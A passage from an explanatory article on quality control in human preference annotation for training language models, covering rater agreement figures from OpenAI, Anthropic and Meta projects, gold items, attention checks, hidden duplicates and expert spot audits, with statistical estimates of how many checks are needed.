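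Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four contains six preference pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so raters could produce many comparisons with little effort. But a rater who rushes through one set of nine can add dozens of bad labels to the data at once. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, learning the particular examples too closely. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt together during training.

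To limit costs, the researchers had only one contractor label each comparison in most cases. They acknowledged that repeat labels would have shown where contractors disagreed.

Contractors who passed a screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The researchers also hired a second group from the same vendors, without screening them, to test whether the model pleased people who had not helped train it. This group agreed 77.3% of the time. The standard errors are about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The second group may have seen easier pairs, or the screening test, which selected for sensitivity to harm, may also have selected people who weighed more considerations and disagreed more often. In either case, the figures don't show that screening raised agreement.

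The instructions also changed between training and testing. For the training data, raters put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. For the final tests, the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A careful rater could therefore correctly give the same pair opposite labels in the two stages, and a supervisor who didn't know about the change would count this as inconsistency.

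In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic reports that it chose crowdworkers mainly by the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Conversations were easy to assess, and the researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge responses well. They did not filter workers by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality.

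The developers examined the choices afterwards and found average agreement of about 63%, which they called poor. Selecting raters by writing skill may have failed, or the conversations may have produced pairs closer in quality than OpenAI's summaries did, but we can't tell which from the agreement rate.

Anthropic's pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, and the researchers think its quality probably improved. They had been updating their models regularly with fresh labels, and they note that some of the apparent benefit of those labels may have come from better raters.

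| Project | Year | Main controls | Labels per pair or query | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 summaries of Reddit posts, OpenAI | 2019 | Gold items, removal of weak raters | One for most queries, five for 5% of them | 46% between raters, 38% between raters and researchers (choice of four) |
| Reddit summaries, OpenAI | 2020 | Paid training, shared questions, regular feedback, checks by researchers | Usually one | 72% between raters, about 73% between raters and researchers |
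| InstructGPT, OpenAI | 2022 | Screening test, training, shared chat room | Usually one | 72.6% between raters |
| Helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic | 2022 | Selection by quality of conversation, no filter on agreement | — | About 63% on average |

These percentages do not rank the projects by the quality of their labels, because the raters judged different material under different rules.

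### Meta's accounts of Llama

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta hired people to write example answers and to compare responses. The raters who compared responses wrote the prompts themselves. This removes one cause of bad labels, because they knew what each prompt meant, whereas InstructGPT's raters had to infer what an unknown customer wanted. But Meta's raters would notice a prompt that someone else wrote, so a supervisor couldn't easily add a gold item to the queue undetected.

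Meta also described a screening process with several stages. Candidates took tests of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, answered questions on sensitive topics, graded responses, and wrote some of their own. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training data, notes that Meta described these tests when discussing people who write model answers, so it is unclear whether the preference raters took them. The survey found no information on the number of annotators or their backgrounds, and no further details on hiring in Meta's follow-up work.

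*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta collected new preferences in each of six rounds. Raters compared responses from two different models and could then edit the better one, so some prompts had three ranked responses, with the edited version on top. Meta's stated purpose for the edits was to get better responses, but a supervisor could also inspect them to check raters' work, since a rater who has barely read a response will struggle to improve it.

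Meta reports using a "quality analysis and human evaluation process" to assess the data, improve its prompts and give raters feedback. That description could fit anything from a weekly spot audit to a full system of reviewer tiers, so an outside team could not copy the process from it.

### Disclosure since 2025

There is even less detail for Llama 4. According to *Decoding Alignment*, the model card (a short public document about a model) mentions classifiers built from language models that help Meta select good prompts and responses. These classifiers filter text, and the description doesn't show how Meta chose its raters, how many of them saw each pair, or how often they agreed.

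In a recent paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, write that annotation currently relies on an "honor code" or on cumbersome checks by experts. They add that engineers who later use the labels usually treat them as a gold standard. They offer no survey or figures to support these claims, so the claims are best read as informed impressions. They are also somewhat at odds with the office hours and video calls reported in 2020.

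Dataset papers can disclose more about their controls than large developers do. *PrivacyAlign*, for example, reported its pilots and its deletion of unreliable raters' work. But many recent datasets get some or all of their labels from AI models, and people then check the models' labels. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, people labelled a random sample of 300 pairs for comparison with the models' labels. Agreement between people approached 80%. Agreement between people and models was around the same level or higher, reaching 90.33% in the best case, and the models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time.

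The researchers conclude that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. As the previous section explained, a judge that always picks the more popular response will match people more often than they match one another. If people agreed with one another 80% of the time and every pair were equally clear, this judge would match a single person about 89% of the time. The models could also agree with one another because they share biases.

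Developers who use AI to label data still have to write instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, reports giving AI judges almost the same guidelines as human raters, with small changes such as removing the lines about using language models.

Some human labels now come from ordinary users instead of hired raters. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows its users two responses and asks which they prefer. *Users as Annotators* explains why the usual checks don't cover these labels. Users know better than hired raters what they wanted to ask, but they aren't paid to be careful. Experts can't review every private question, and the company can't plant gold items or hidden duplicates because the users write the prompts.

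As a substitute, the paper proposes drawing the two responses from models of unequal strength. Attentive users should favour the stronger model more often, while people who click at random will split their votes evenly. But as in the effort model from the first section, an attentive user comparing two similar models can produce the same votes as a careless user comparing very unequal ones. To separate the two cases, the researchers suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to establish how often the stronger model really wins. The check on unpaid users therefore still depends on a small set of labels from people the developer trusts.

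## How do gold items work, and how many are needed?

A gold item is a pair with a known answer that a vendor hides in a rater's queue. It is useful only if nearly all careful people agree on which response is better. Many preference pairs don't meet this condition, so vendors have to choose gold items carefully.

### From candidate pair to retired item

The vendor first looks for candidate gold items, preferably among the pairs that raters are about to judge. Suppose raters must choose the safer of two responses to a user who asks how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad. One response advises against it and suggests talking to friends or a therapist, while the other recommends posting negative comments. Nearly everyone who reads both will pick the first, so the pair is a good candidate. It comes from a 2025 paper on golden questions by Liu and colleagues, which also gives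 examples that would not work, such as two similar short histories of the bed. A careful rater could choose either history, so a "wrong" answer would not show that the rater was careless.

Next, the vendor has to establish the correct answer for each candidate pair. It can ask several experts to judge each pair independently and keep only the pairs on which they all agree. It can also use a reward model to find pairs with an obvious winner and ask experts to check those, which takes much less expert time.

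The gold items then go into the raters' queues. An example configuration in *Quality Control Features*, the documentation for the annotation program Potato, inserts one gold item every 20 items. By default, the platform CrowdFlower gave new workers a quiz of ten gold items, then included one in every page of ten tasks, according to *All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018).

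As the rater works, the software compares their answers to gold items with the key. By default, Potato doesn't show raters the result, but it gives the supervisor a list of those who fall below a set accuracy, such as 70% after ten gold items. The supervisor might then give the rater more gold items, ask an expert to look at the rater's recent labels, or explain the instructions again.

Gold items also need upkeep. Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent application, describes removing older items and those that prove too subjective. In *SemStyle* (2018), a project on image captions, workers had to get at least 70% of the gold items right. The researchers revised or removed the few items that workers kept missing, and added new ones from ordinary questions on which all three workers had agreed. CrowdFlower never showed anyone the same gold item twice,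 so the size of the pool limited how much each person could do. With a pool of 100, and one gold item in every 20 items, a rater would run out after 2,000 items.

### Near-certain answers that look ordinary

Liu and colleagues say a gold item should have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the work. If the gold items look different, a rater can concentrate on them and skim everything else.

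Their algorithm starts with a reward model's scores for the two responses. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these into an estimated preference probability, p̂, and the algorithm then measures how far that estimate is from an even split:

certainty = 2 × |p̂ − ½|

A score gap of 0.2 gives a p̂ of about 0.55 and a certainty of 0.1, while a gap of 3 gives a p̂ of about 0.95 and a certainty of 0.9. The algorithm ranks every pair in the batch by certainty and takes as many of the top pairs as the vendor needs. The candidates have the same format as the ordinary work because they come from the same batch.

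The researchers tested this idea by running a Skywork reward model on six preference datasets. On the most certain tenth of pairs, the model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time in most datasets. Adding less certain pairs lowered the match rate, and two other reward models showed the same pattern. However, a match rate just above 90% would leave almost one pair in ten with a disputed answer. Some recorded labels were also not direct human choices, since GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the model's shortlist.

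The two criteria also conflict, because the pairs with the most certain answers in a batch are by definition unusual. A rater may notice that a pair with one flat refusal and one reckless answer is probably a test.

### Gold items against attention checks

An attention check more or less gives the rater the answer, so it needs no expert and its correct answer is clear, but raters can easily spot it. Potato's example settings insert one every ten items, warn the rater after two failures, and block them after five. The settings also fail any answer given in under three seconds.

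To compare these checks with gold items, Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Each person chose the safer response in seven ordinary pairs and two checks, with a bonus for passing both checks. For 45 people, the checks were the algorithm's two most certain pairs, each with an estimated preference probability above 0.9999. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select.

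The researchers measured quality by accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs. They chose pairs where a reward model strongly favoured the response that the original dataset marked as better, and they counted that response as correct.

| Type of check | Accuracy of people who passed both checks | Accuracy of people who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
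| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that gold items are better at distinguishing good raters. The direction is plausible, but the two gaps differ by only about four points. Each person judged only seven ordinary pairs, so a single mistake lowered their accuracy by 14 points. The standard error of the difference between the gaps is about five points or more by a simple binomial calculation, so chance could easily explain the difference.

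Two gold items are too few to reliably tell careful raters from guessers. Someone who guessed on both would pass a quarter of the time, while a careful rater who gets 95% of such items right would fail at least one about 10% of the time.

The sentence added in the instructed checks could also contradict the task. In the version reproduced in the paper, the sentence on the former-partner pair is an instruction to select the response that recommends negative comments, even though the task is to choose the safer one. Someone who read both responses carefully but missed the sentence would fail the check.

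Everyone in the experiment worked with checks, so comparing the people who passed with those who failed gives evidence about sorting raters but can't show whether gold items made anyone more careful.

There is better evidence that gold items improve work when they give feedback, though it comes from a different task. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to draw boxes around faces in photographs. Gold items that periodically showed workers how accurate they had been raised quality, whereas paying more for crowded images, offering bonuses, splitting up the task, and having workers improve one another's boxes did not. The best version tested workers at the start and during the work, with warnings and bonuses, and raised accuracy by 7.5% over the baseline.

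Faces have definite edges, so feedback on a box drawn around one corrects an error. Feedback on a preference may instead teach the rater to imitate the person who wrote the answer key. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that the choice of feedback examples can introduce bias even in other kinds of work. The vendor also can't reuse an item to test a rater who has already seen its answer.

### Twenty items or a hundred?

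Suppose careful raters give the trusted answer on 95% of gold items. Under the coin-flip model from the first section, a rater with effort rate η then answers correctly with probability

0.95η + (1 − η)/2

At η = 0.6, this is 0.57 + 0.20, or 77%. If the supervisor flags everyone who gets 16 or fewer out of 20 right, the binomial distribution gives the share of each group that would be flagged. The table shows this test and some shorter and longer ones.

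| Gold items | Flag the rater at | Careful raters flagged (η = 1) | Flagged at η = 0.8 | Flagged at η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 or fewer correct | 0.1% | 4% | 18% |
| 20 | 16 or fewer correct | 1.6% | 30% | 71% |
| 100 | 80 or fewer correct | under 0.1% | 6% | 80% |
| 100 | 88 or fewer correct | 0.4% | 76% | 99.8% |

The first row corresponds to Potato's example of a 70% pass mark after ten items. That test would miss most raters who guess on 40% of their work, and a rater who guessed on everything would still pass about 17% of the time. A twenty-item test catches serious neglect much more reliably but still misses most raters at η = 0.8.

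A longer test needs a different pass mark. With 100 items, careful raters average 95 correct answers and raters at η = 0.6 average 77, so a pass mark of 80 is too close to the lower average. Raising it to 88 flags nearly all raters at η = 0.6 and still very few careful ones.

A gold score can also be used to estimate effort, but the estimate is imprecise when the test is short. A score of 16 out of 20 gives an effort rate of about 0.67, with an approximate 95% range of 0.3 to 1. A score of 80 out of 100 gives the same estimate with a range of 0.5 to 0.84.

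*Cheaper and Better* (2015) shows why this uncertainty matters when choosing workers. In a simulation with 31 workers and ten control questions, a method that allowed for noise in the scores selected fewer than ten workers. Their combined answers were more accurate than those of a larger group that used the whole budget. Adding control questions improved every method tested.

Gold items take time to accumulate. If one item in 20 is gold, a rater must complete 400 items to see 20 gold items and 2,000 to see 100. If each comparison takes five minutes, that is about 33 hours of work for 20 gold items and 167 hours for 100. A part-time rater could finish a six-week contract before reaching the hundredth gold item. An opening quiz gives an earlier result, but raters may work more carefully during a quiz than they do a month later.

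Repeated testing also raises the risk of false alarms. If the supervisor applies the 20-item test to ten successive sets, about 15% of fully careful raters will fail at least once. A running total avoids many of these false alarms, but it responds slowly when a previously good rater becomes careless.

In 2013, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, derived a rule of thumb for a related problem. People estimated quantities such as prices, and the researchers used control questions to correct each person's bias before averaging the answers. If each person answers ℓ questions in total, including k control questions, the error in the averages is proportional to

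(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

Using too few control questions makes the bias corrections poor, but each one added leaves fewer answers for the questions that matter. The best number of control questions is roughly the square root of the total number of questions, which gives about 20 out of 400, or 100 out of 10,000. A method that also judges people by their answers to ordinary questions usually needs fewer.

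This rule doesn't transfer directly to preference annotation. A developer who buys one label per pair can't average several answers, and may want to find careless raters even if that takes more gold items than the rule suggests.

For preference annotation, the golden-questions paper recommends a few tens of items, up to about a hundred, which fits the calculations above. In its theory, raters who can earn a bonus may reduce their effort until they only just expect to pass. The pass mark must then rise with the number of gold items to keep effort at the level the developer wants, and adding items reduces mistakes in awarding the bonus more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest.

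### Easy tests for difficult work

Passing an easy gold item is weak evidence of skill. A rater who can see that posting hurtful comments is a bad idea may still be fooled by a confident but irrelevant answer about number theory. A rater could also pass many easy items without reading them by using a chatbot.

Very easy items may be poor tests of effort if low effort shrinks the score gap, as in the alternative model described earlier. A preference probability of 0.9999 corresponds to a gap of about 9.2. At half effort, the gap is half as wide, but the rater still gives the right answer 99% of the time, so 100 such items would produce only about one mistake on average.

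The best difficulty for a gold item therefore depends on how raters behave when they make less effort. Under the alternative model, an item's information about a small drop in effort is proportional to g²p(1 − p), where g is the score gap and p is the preference probability. This peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where 92% of careful raters agree. An item with that gap gives about 50 times as much information as one with p = 0.9999. Under the coin-flip model, more certain items are always more informative. The Prolific experiment doesn't settle which model is closer to the truth, so a mixture of near-certain and moderately clear items seems safer than using only the top-ranked ones.

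Harder items require a longer test. Suppose a supervisor will accept flagging 5% of careful raters and wants to catch 80% of raters with η = 0.6 under the coin-flip model. The test needs about 17 items if careful raters agree with the key 95% of the time, but nearly 80 if they agree only 80% of the time.

To test skill, a vendor can use difficult pairs that have a provable answer, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem, one with a subtle error. The supervisor should score these separately from the easy items, because a rater who passes the easy items but fails the mathematics may be careful but unsuited to mathematical work.

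### Items that raters recognise or share

Gold items lose their value once raters know which ones they are. Checco and colleagues showed that raters who pool information can recognise a small gold set, even if no individual sees the same item twice. A rater working alone can also recognise gold items if they look dated, as the gold items in OpenAI's 2019 project did.

A rater who recognises the gold items can score 95% on them while guessing on everything else. The supervisor would then see a high gold score but falling agreement on clear ordinary pairs. That mismatch is a reason for an expert to review some of the rater's ordinary work, though a faulty gold set could also cause it.

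The obvious defence is a larger pool of gold items, with new ones added from each batch and old ones retired regularly. The vendor has to pay for writing and checking these items, and for raters' time answering questions whose answers it already has. Programmatic gold, which David Oleson and colleagues proposed in 2011, reduces the cost of making the items. The vendor takes material with a known answer and alters it in a way that should change the answer. As Liu and colleagues describe the method, people first audit earlier annotations to decide which alterations to use.

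Software could quickly produce many gold items for preference pairs by copying a sound response and changing a date, removing a necessary step, or breaking a requested word limit. Annotators should then prefer the original. However, two nearly identical responses would stand out in a queue where most pairs differ throughout. Another model could reword the altered copy, but someone would need to check that it hadn't improved the response or added other errors. If the program makes only a few kinds of change, the gold items will also test only for those errors. Checco and colleagues found that generating gold items programmatically doesn't fully prevent them from being recognized, so the vendor still has to retire them.

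### Wrong keys and personal taste

A few wrong answers in the key can cause many more careful raters to be flagged. In the 20-item test, a cut at 16 flags 1.6% of careful raters when the key is correct. If the key has the wrong answer for one item, so that 95% of careful raters "fail" it, the share rises to about 6%. With two such items, it is about 21%.

Wrong answer keys can be easy to find once enough people have answered. If most raters who do well on the other gold items miss one particular item, its key is probably wrong or the pair is ambiguous. Potato reports which items people miss most often. In the *SemStyle* project, workers could also challenge a gold answer, and some challenges succeeded.

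Turning ordinary pairs into gold when raters agree is cheap, but three matching answers are not enough for preferences. For example, a batch might contain equal numbers of clear pairs, where 95% of careful raters prefer the same response, and ambiguous pairs, where only 60% do. If three careful raters judge each pair, about a quarter of the unanimous pairs will be ambiguous. On about a quarter of those, all three raters will have chosen the less popular response. Requiring ten matching answers reduces the ambiguous share to about 1% but requires many more labels.

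Potato doesn't count AI raters towards this kind of promotion, because tools that rely on the same reference data can make the same mistakes. Gold items selected by a reward model carry a similar risk. If the model favours long responses, the answer key may too, and an expert who sees the model's choice first may accept it. Experts should therefore judge the pairs before seeing the model's answer.

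The correct answers should also be balanced between the left and right of the screen, and between longer and shorter responses. If the longer response is correct on 17 of 20 items, a rater who always chooses it will pass without reading anything.

Differences in taste are harder to deal with, because an answer key can be consistent and still reflect one expert's preferences. An expert who likes short answers may write a key that fails raters who prefer detail. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotation assumes people have stable preferences for it to record, that this assumption holds better for some tasks and raters than others, and that the field has no tools for checking where it holds. A vendor can reduce the influence of one expert's taste by asking people with varied backgrounds to approve each key and dropping any pair on which they disagree, but this leaves few gold items for subjects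 such as poetry.

Checco and colleagues mention an older proposal by Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) that could help with subjective questions. The vendor adds a factual question that takes about as much effort to answer honestly, instead of writing a key for the subjective one. For example, before choosing the better of two poems, a rater might have to say which one changes speaker halfway through. A wrong answer suggests careless reading, whichever poem the rater prefers.

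## What do hidden duplicates reveal about a rater?

With hidden duplicates, a vendor compares a rater's answers with their earlier answers to the same items, so nobody has to write an answer key. This means vendors can use them on poems, jokes and other material that is too subjective for gold items.

### Choosing, spacing and swapping the pairs

Liu and colleagues propose that the vendor draw the duplicates at random from the rater's own work. A rater with 1,000 ordinary pairs and 50 duplicates therefore makes 1,050 choices. Random selection matters because a set of easy duplicates would overstate how consistent the rater is on the other pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest drawing some duplicates from each type of content if the work is varied.

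If several raters judge the same pairs twice, the vendor also learns about the pairs. When most raters reverse their answers on a pair, they probably find the two responses about equally good. When each rater gives the same answer twice but the raters disagree with one another, their tastes probably differ.

The wait before repeating an item should be long enough for the rater to forget the first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items in between and, where possible, showing the duplicate in a different working session. At five minutes per comparison, 20 items take less than two hours, and a rater could easily remember an odd prompt for that long. For more thorough checks, they suggest waiting one or two weeks.

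But raters can also improve between the two showings. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares each person's labels on the same texts before and after the main work to study how their competence develops. A rater who changes an answer after a calibration session may have learned something, so the vendor should avoid placing the two showings on either side of a change in training or instructions.

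The vendor must also decide whether to swap the positions of the two responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which had people rate the similarity of paired responses, reversed the order on every repeat. Swapping exposes position bias, the habit of favouring one side of the screen. A rater who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent if the responses stay in place, but will contradict themselves on every repeat if the responses switch sides. A rater who clicks at random will agree with themselves about 50% of the time either way.

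Swapping only half of the duplicates is more informative than swapping all or none. Suppose a rater judges 70% of pairs carefully and clicks on the left for the other 30%, treating each pair the same way both times. Self-consistency will be 100% on the unswapped duplicates and 70% on the swapped ones. The 30-point gap is the share of pairs that the rater decides by position. The average is 85%, the same as for a rater who judges 70% of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest, so it still gives the right effort rate.

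A supervisor who only wants to find raters who favor the left side can count left clicks, which is more efficient than checking duplicates because every label provides evidence. This rater would choose the left side about 65% of the time. The supervisor still needs to swap the order of the responses in some duplicates, or the habit will inflate the rater's measured self-consistency.

### From self-consistency to effort

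Liu and colleagues extend their coin-flip model to repeated pairs. A rater who guesses on a pair has an even chance of giving the same answer twice. A careful rater usually repeats the answer but may honestly change their mind, with probability δ/2. If η is the effort rate, then

P(same answer twice) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

Suppose a rater is consistent on 85% of duplicates. If careful people never change their minds, δ is zero and the effort rate η is 0.7. But with only 50 duplicates, the 95% interval for η runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, so the rater could be guessing on anywhere from a tenth to half of the work.

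The same 85% could also come from a fully careful rater who changes their mind on 15% of pairs (δ = 0.3). Duplicates alone can't distinguish this person from someone who guesses on 30% of pairs. A vendor could estimate δ by giving duplicates to trusted raters. If those raters are always careful and repeat their answers 95% of the time, δ is 0.1, and the estimated effort of the rater with 85% agreement rises from 0.7 to about 0.78. Liu and colleagues set δ at 0.02 in their main pay calculations and tried values up to 0.2, but they did not measure it on raters.

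The formula also treats attention as a single state that covers both showings. This makes sense if carelessness depends on the pair, as with a rater who skims every long piece of code. It makes less sense if carelessness depends on the time of day. If attention is drawn afresh at each showing, the rater is careful both times with probability η², and a guess on either occasion reduces the chance of a match to one half. With δ at zero, the formula becomes

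P(same answer twice) = ½ + η²/2

Self-consistency of 85% now gives an effort rate of 0.84 instead of 0.7. If a supervisor requires 0.8, the rater passes only under this assumption. Real raters probably fall between the two assumptions, because attention depends on both the pair and the moment. A longer wait before repeating a pair makes the rater's attention more likely to differ between the two showings, since they may be tired on one day and fresh on another.

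The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the effort rate of a rater who is consistent on 85% of duplicates, with δ at zero.

| Number of duplicates | One state of attention (estimate 0.70) | Fresh attention each time (estimate 0.84) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.39 to 1 | 0.62 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.71 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| 200 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.89 |

Collecting more duplicates narrows each interval but doesn't show which column to use.

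Ghafouri and colleagues say that 15 to 20 duplicates per rater are enough for a reliable estimate. The table suggests that this is only enough to identify raters who guess most of the time. In their budget example, five raters each judge 2,000 items and repeat 5% of them, which gives 100 duplicates per rater. At 50 cents a label, the repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

### Minority tastes and expert checks

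Hidden duplicates don't penalise a rater for an unusual preference. Suppose 80% of careful people prefer the longer response on a set of pairs, and one rater reliably prefers the shorter one. This rater will rarely match an expert who shares the majority's preference, but will nearly always match their own earlier answers.

Hidden duplicates also help distinguish the two earlier cases that produced the same kappa of 0.36. If δ is zero, fully careful raters will be consistent on all their duplicates. Raters who guess on 40% of items will be consistent on about 80% of duplicates if they guess on either both showings of an item or neither, and on 68% if guessing on the first showing has no bearing on whether they guess on the second.

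Liu and colleagues compare duplicates with expert checks by asking how strongly each result depends on the rater's effort. For duplicates, the strength of the signal is 1 − δ. For expert checks, it is the average over all pairs of

4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

where pₑ is the probability that the expert prefers the first response. Duplicates are more informative per item when 1 − δ is the larger number.

If p and pₑ are both 0.8, the expert signal is 0.36, and duplicates are more informative than expert review unless careful raters reverse their answers on more than 32% of pairs. If both probabilities are 0.95, the expert signal is 0.81, and that limit falls to about 10%. This is why the researchers find that duplicates help most on ambiguous data, where an expert may need to inspect hundreds of labels per rater.

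For a rater with an effort rate of 0.8, their formulas imply that one duplicate with δ = 0.02 gives about 18 times as much information as one expert check on a pair with p = 0.8, so the possible saving is large. This result is theoretical. The error rates they plot for duplicates come from 10,000 simulated trials at each setting, and the simulation generated its answers from the same formula that the method uses, so it can't show whether real raters follow that formula.

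On ambiguous pairs, hidden duplicates have an advantage over expert checks only to the extent that people agree with themselves more than they agree with others. This depends on why the pair is ambiguous. If people have firm but different tastes, each person will usually give the same answer twice. But they may instead be nearly indifferent, as with two similar histories of the bed. Suppose every careful rater makes a fresh choice at each showing and picks the first response with probability p. A careful rater is then as likely to repeat an answer as two different careful raters are to agree, so a duplicate carries no more information than an expert check.

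### Raters who are consistently wrong

Swapping the order of the responses doesn't expose a rater who always picks the longer one. The formula gives this rater an effort rate of 1, although they may not have read either response. The same problem arises with any fixed shortcut, such as choosing the response with more bullet points.

Careful raters can also be consistently wrong. A rater who is fooled by a confident answer about number theory will probably be fooled by it again next week, and one who misreads "helpful" will misread it the same way both times. To find such misreadings, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they reach their judgements, or checking whether interpretations of the same item differ between groups.

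Paying raters for consistency could make shortcuts more attractive. Liu and colleagues propose basing part of a rater's pay on self-consistency. In their model, as the number of duplicates grows, pay that rises steadily with the share of duplicates a rater answers the same way approaches the ideal contract faster than a pass-or-fail bonus does. But raters in the model can choose only how often to be careful, whereas a real rater could choose the longer response every time and collect the full payment with almost no effort.

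Gold items balanced for length can catch some of these people, who would be consistent on every duplicate but fail about half of the gold items. This works only for shortcuts the vendor thought of when choosing the gold items.

### How often people contradict themselves

Intra-annotator agreement is how consistently one person labels the same item. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) cites *Consistency is key*, by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, which uses this measure to separate different causes of variation in labels. Comparing one person's repeated answers largely removes the differences of taste that complicate agreement between people.

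How consistently raters repeat their own labels varies greatly between tasks. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and labelled many of the same phrases again weeks or months later. The labels matched more than 99% of the time. The author regards this as an upper bound because formulaic phrases are the easiest to label consistently. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), people marked errors in spoken descriptions of video clips and later repeated 30 clips. For the Italian descriptions, kappa between the two passes ranged from 0.19 for missing names to 0.66 for English-sounding phrases. Neither result gives a target for preference pairs, so a vendor would need to measure trusted raters on the same kind of work.

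Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets that contain scores on a 100-point scale instead of choices between two responses. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was. The researchers looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and they called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

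| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rate for individual raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

These rates are not failure rates on hidden duplicates. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70 pairs with identical prompts, people scored two different answers differently, as they should if one answer is better.

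A robustness check in the same paper adds to the doubt. At the same similarity threshold, it includes 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683 and classifies 55% of them as inconsistent. The rate stays at about 54% to 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. If unstable opinions were the main cause, identical prompts should produce more consistent scores, so differences between the responses probably explain much of the result.

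The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater inconsistently scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater scored an accurate explanation of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game, 89 one time and 15 another. The paper doesn't give the total number of exact repeats, so these cases show that raters contradict themselves but not how often.

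The paper classifies 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning answers with no real opinion behind them. It calls another 14 "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers acknowledge that these categories are their own interpretations. They also argue that inattention can't fully explain the inconsistency, because people who pass attention checks are inconsistent too. This is weak evidence, since a rater can pass an easy check and still skim the next response.

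The PluriHarms figure has a different problem, because nobody in that dataset rated the same prompt twice. The researchers instead used seven pairs of similar prompts, and judged that four of the pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a school records grades, and the second asked about pupils' personal details more broadly. By the researchers' classification, the scores in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results differed in the expected direction.

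The other three pairs contained the same request in different words and provide better evidence. People's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. These results show that wording affects people's scores, but a hidden duplicate would keep the wording the same.

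Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency, again without repeats, by comparing how much each person's scores varied within a theme such as privacy with how much random selections of that person's scores varied. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild privacy violations from serious ones could therefore look inconsistent. Raters with above-median inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest, so removing them would also shift the data toward higher harm scores.

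## How do spot audits and reviewer tiers work, and who checks the reviewers?

In a spot audit, an expert relabels a sample of the items a rater has finished. Unlike hidden duplicates, an audit can expose a rater who makes the same mistake every time, provided the expert doesn't make it too. But experts are expensive, so the size of the sample matters.

### How many labels must an expert inspect?

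Suppose an expert labels a random sample of a rater's pairs, and the vendor counts how often the two people match. Under the coin-flip model, Liu and colleagues give the expected share of matches as

(1 + c̄η) / 2

Here c̄ is the strength of the expert signal from the previous section, the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½) over all pairs. It measures how clear the pairs are to both careful raters and the expert. It is 0 if every pair splits careful raters evenly, and 1 if careful raters and the expert would all choose the same response in each pair. An expert with unusual tastes also lowers it.

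Carelessness has a smaller effect on the match rate when the pairs are unclear, as it does on agreement between raters. If effort falls from 1 to 0.6, the expected match rate drops by about 16 points when p and pₑ are both 0.95, but by only about 7 points when both are 0.8.

The table shows roughly how many labels the expert must inspect to catch 80% of careless raters while wrongly flagging 5% of careful ones. It assumes that the expert is always careful and shares the careful raters' tastes, and that the vendor knows c̄.

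| p on every pair | c̄ | Labels needed if the careless rater has η = 0.8 | Labels needed if η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 5,900 | 1,500 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1,100 | 270 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 240 | 65 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 100 | 30 |

Halving c̄ roughly quadruples the expert's work. A test with gold items needs fewer labels to meet the same standard, because a gold item has a fixed answer, while an expert's choice on a debatable pair is partly random.

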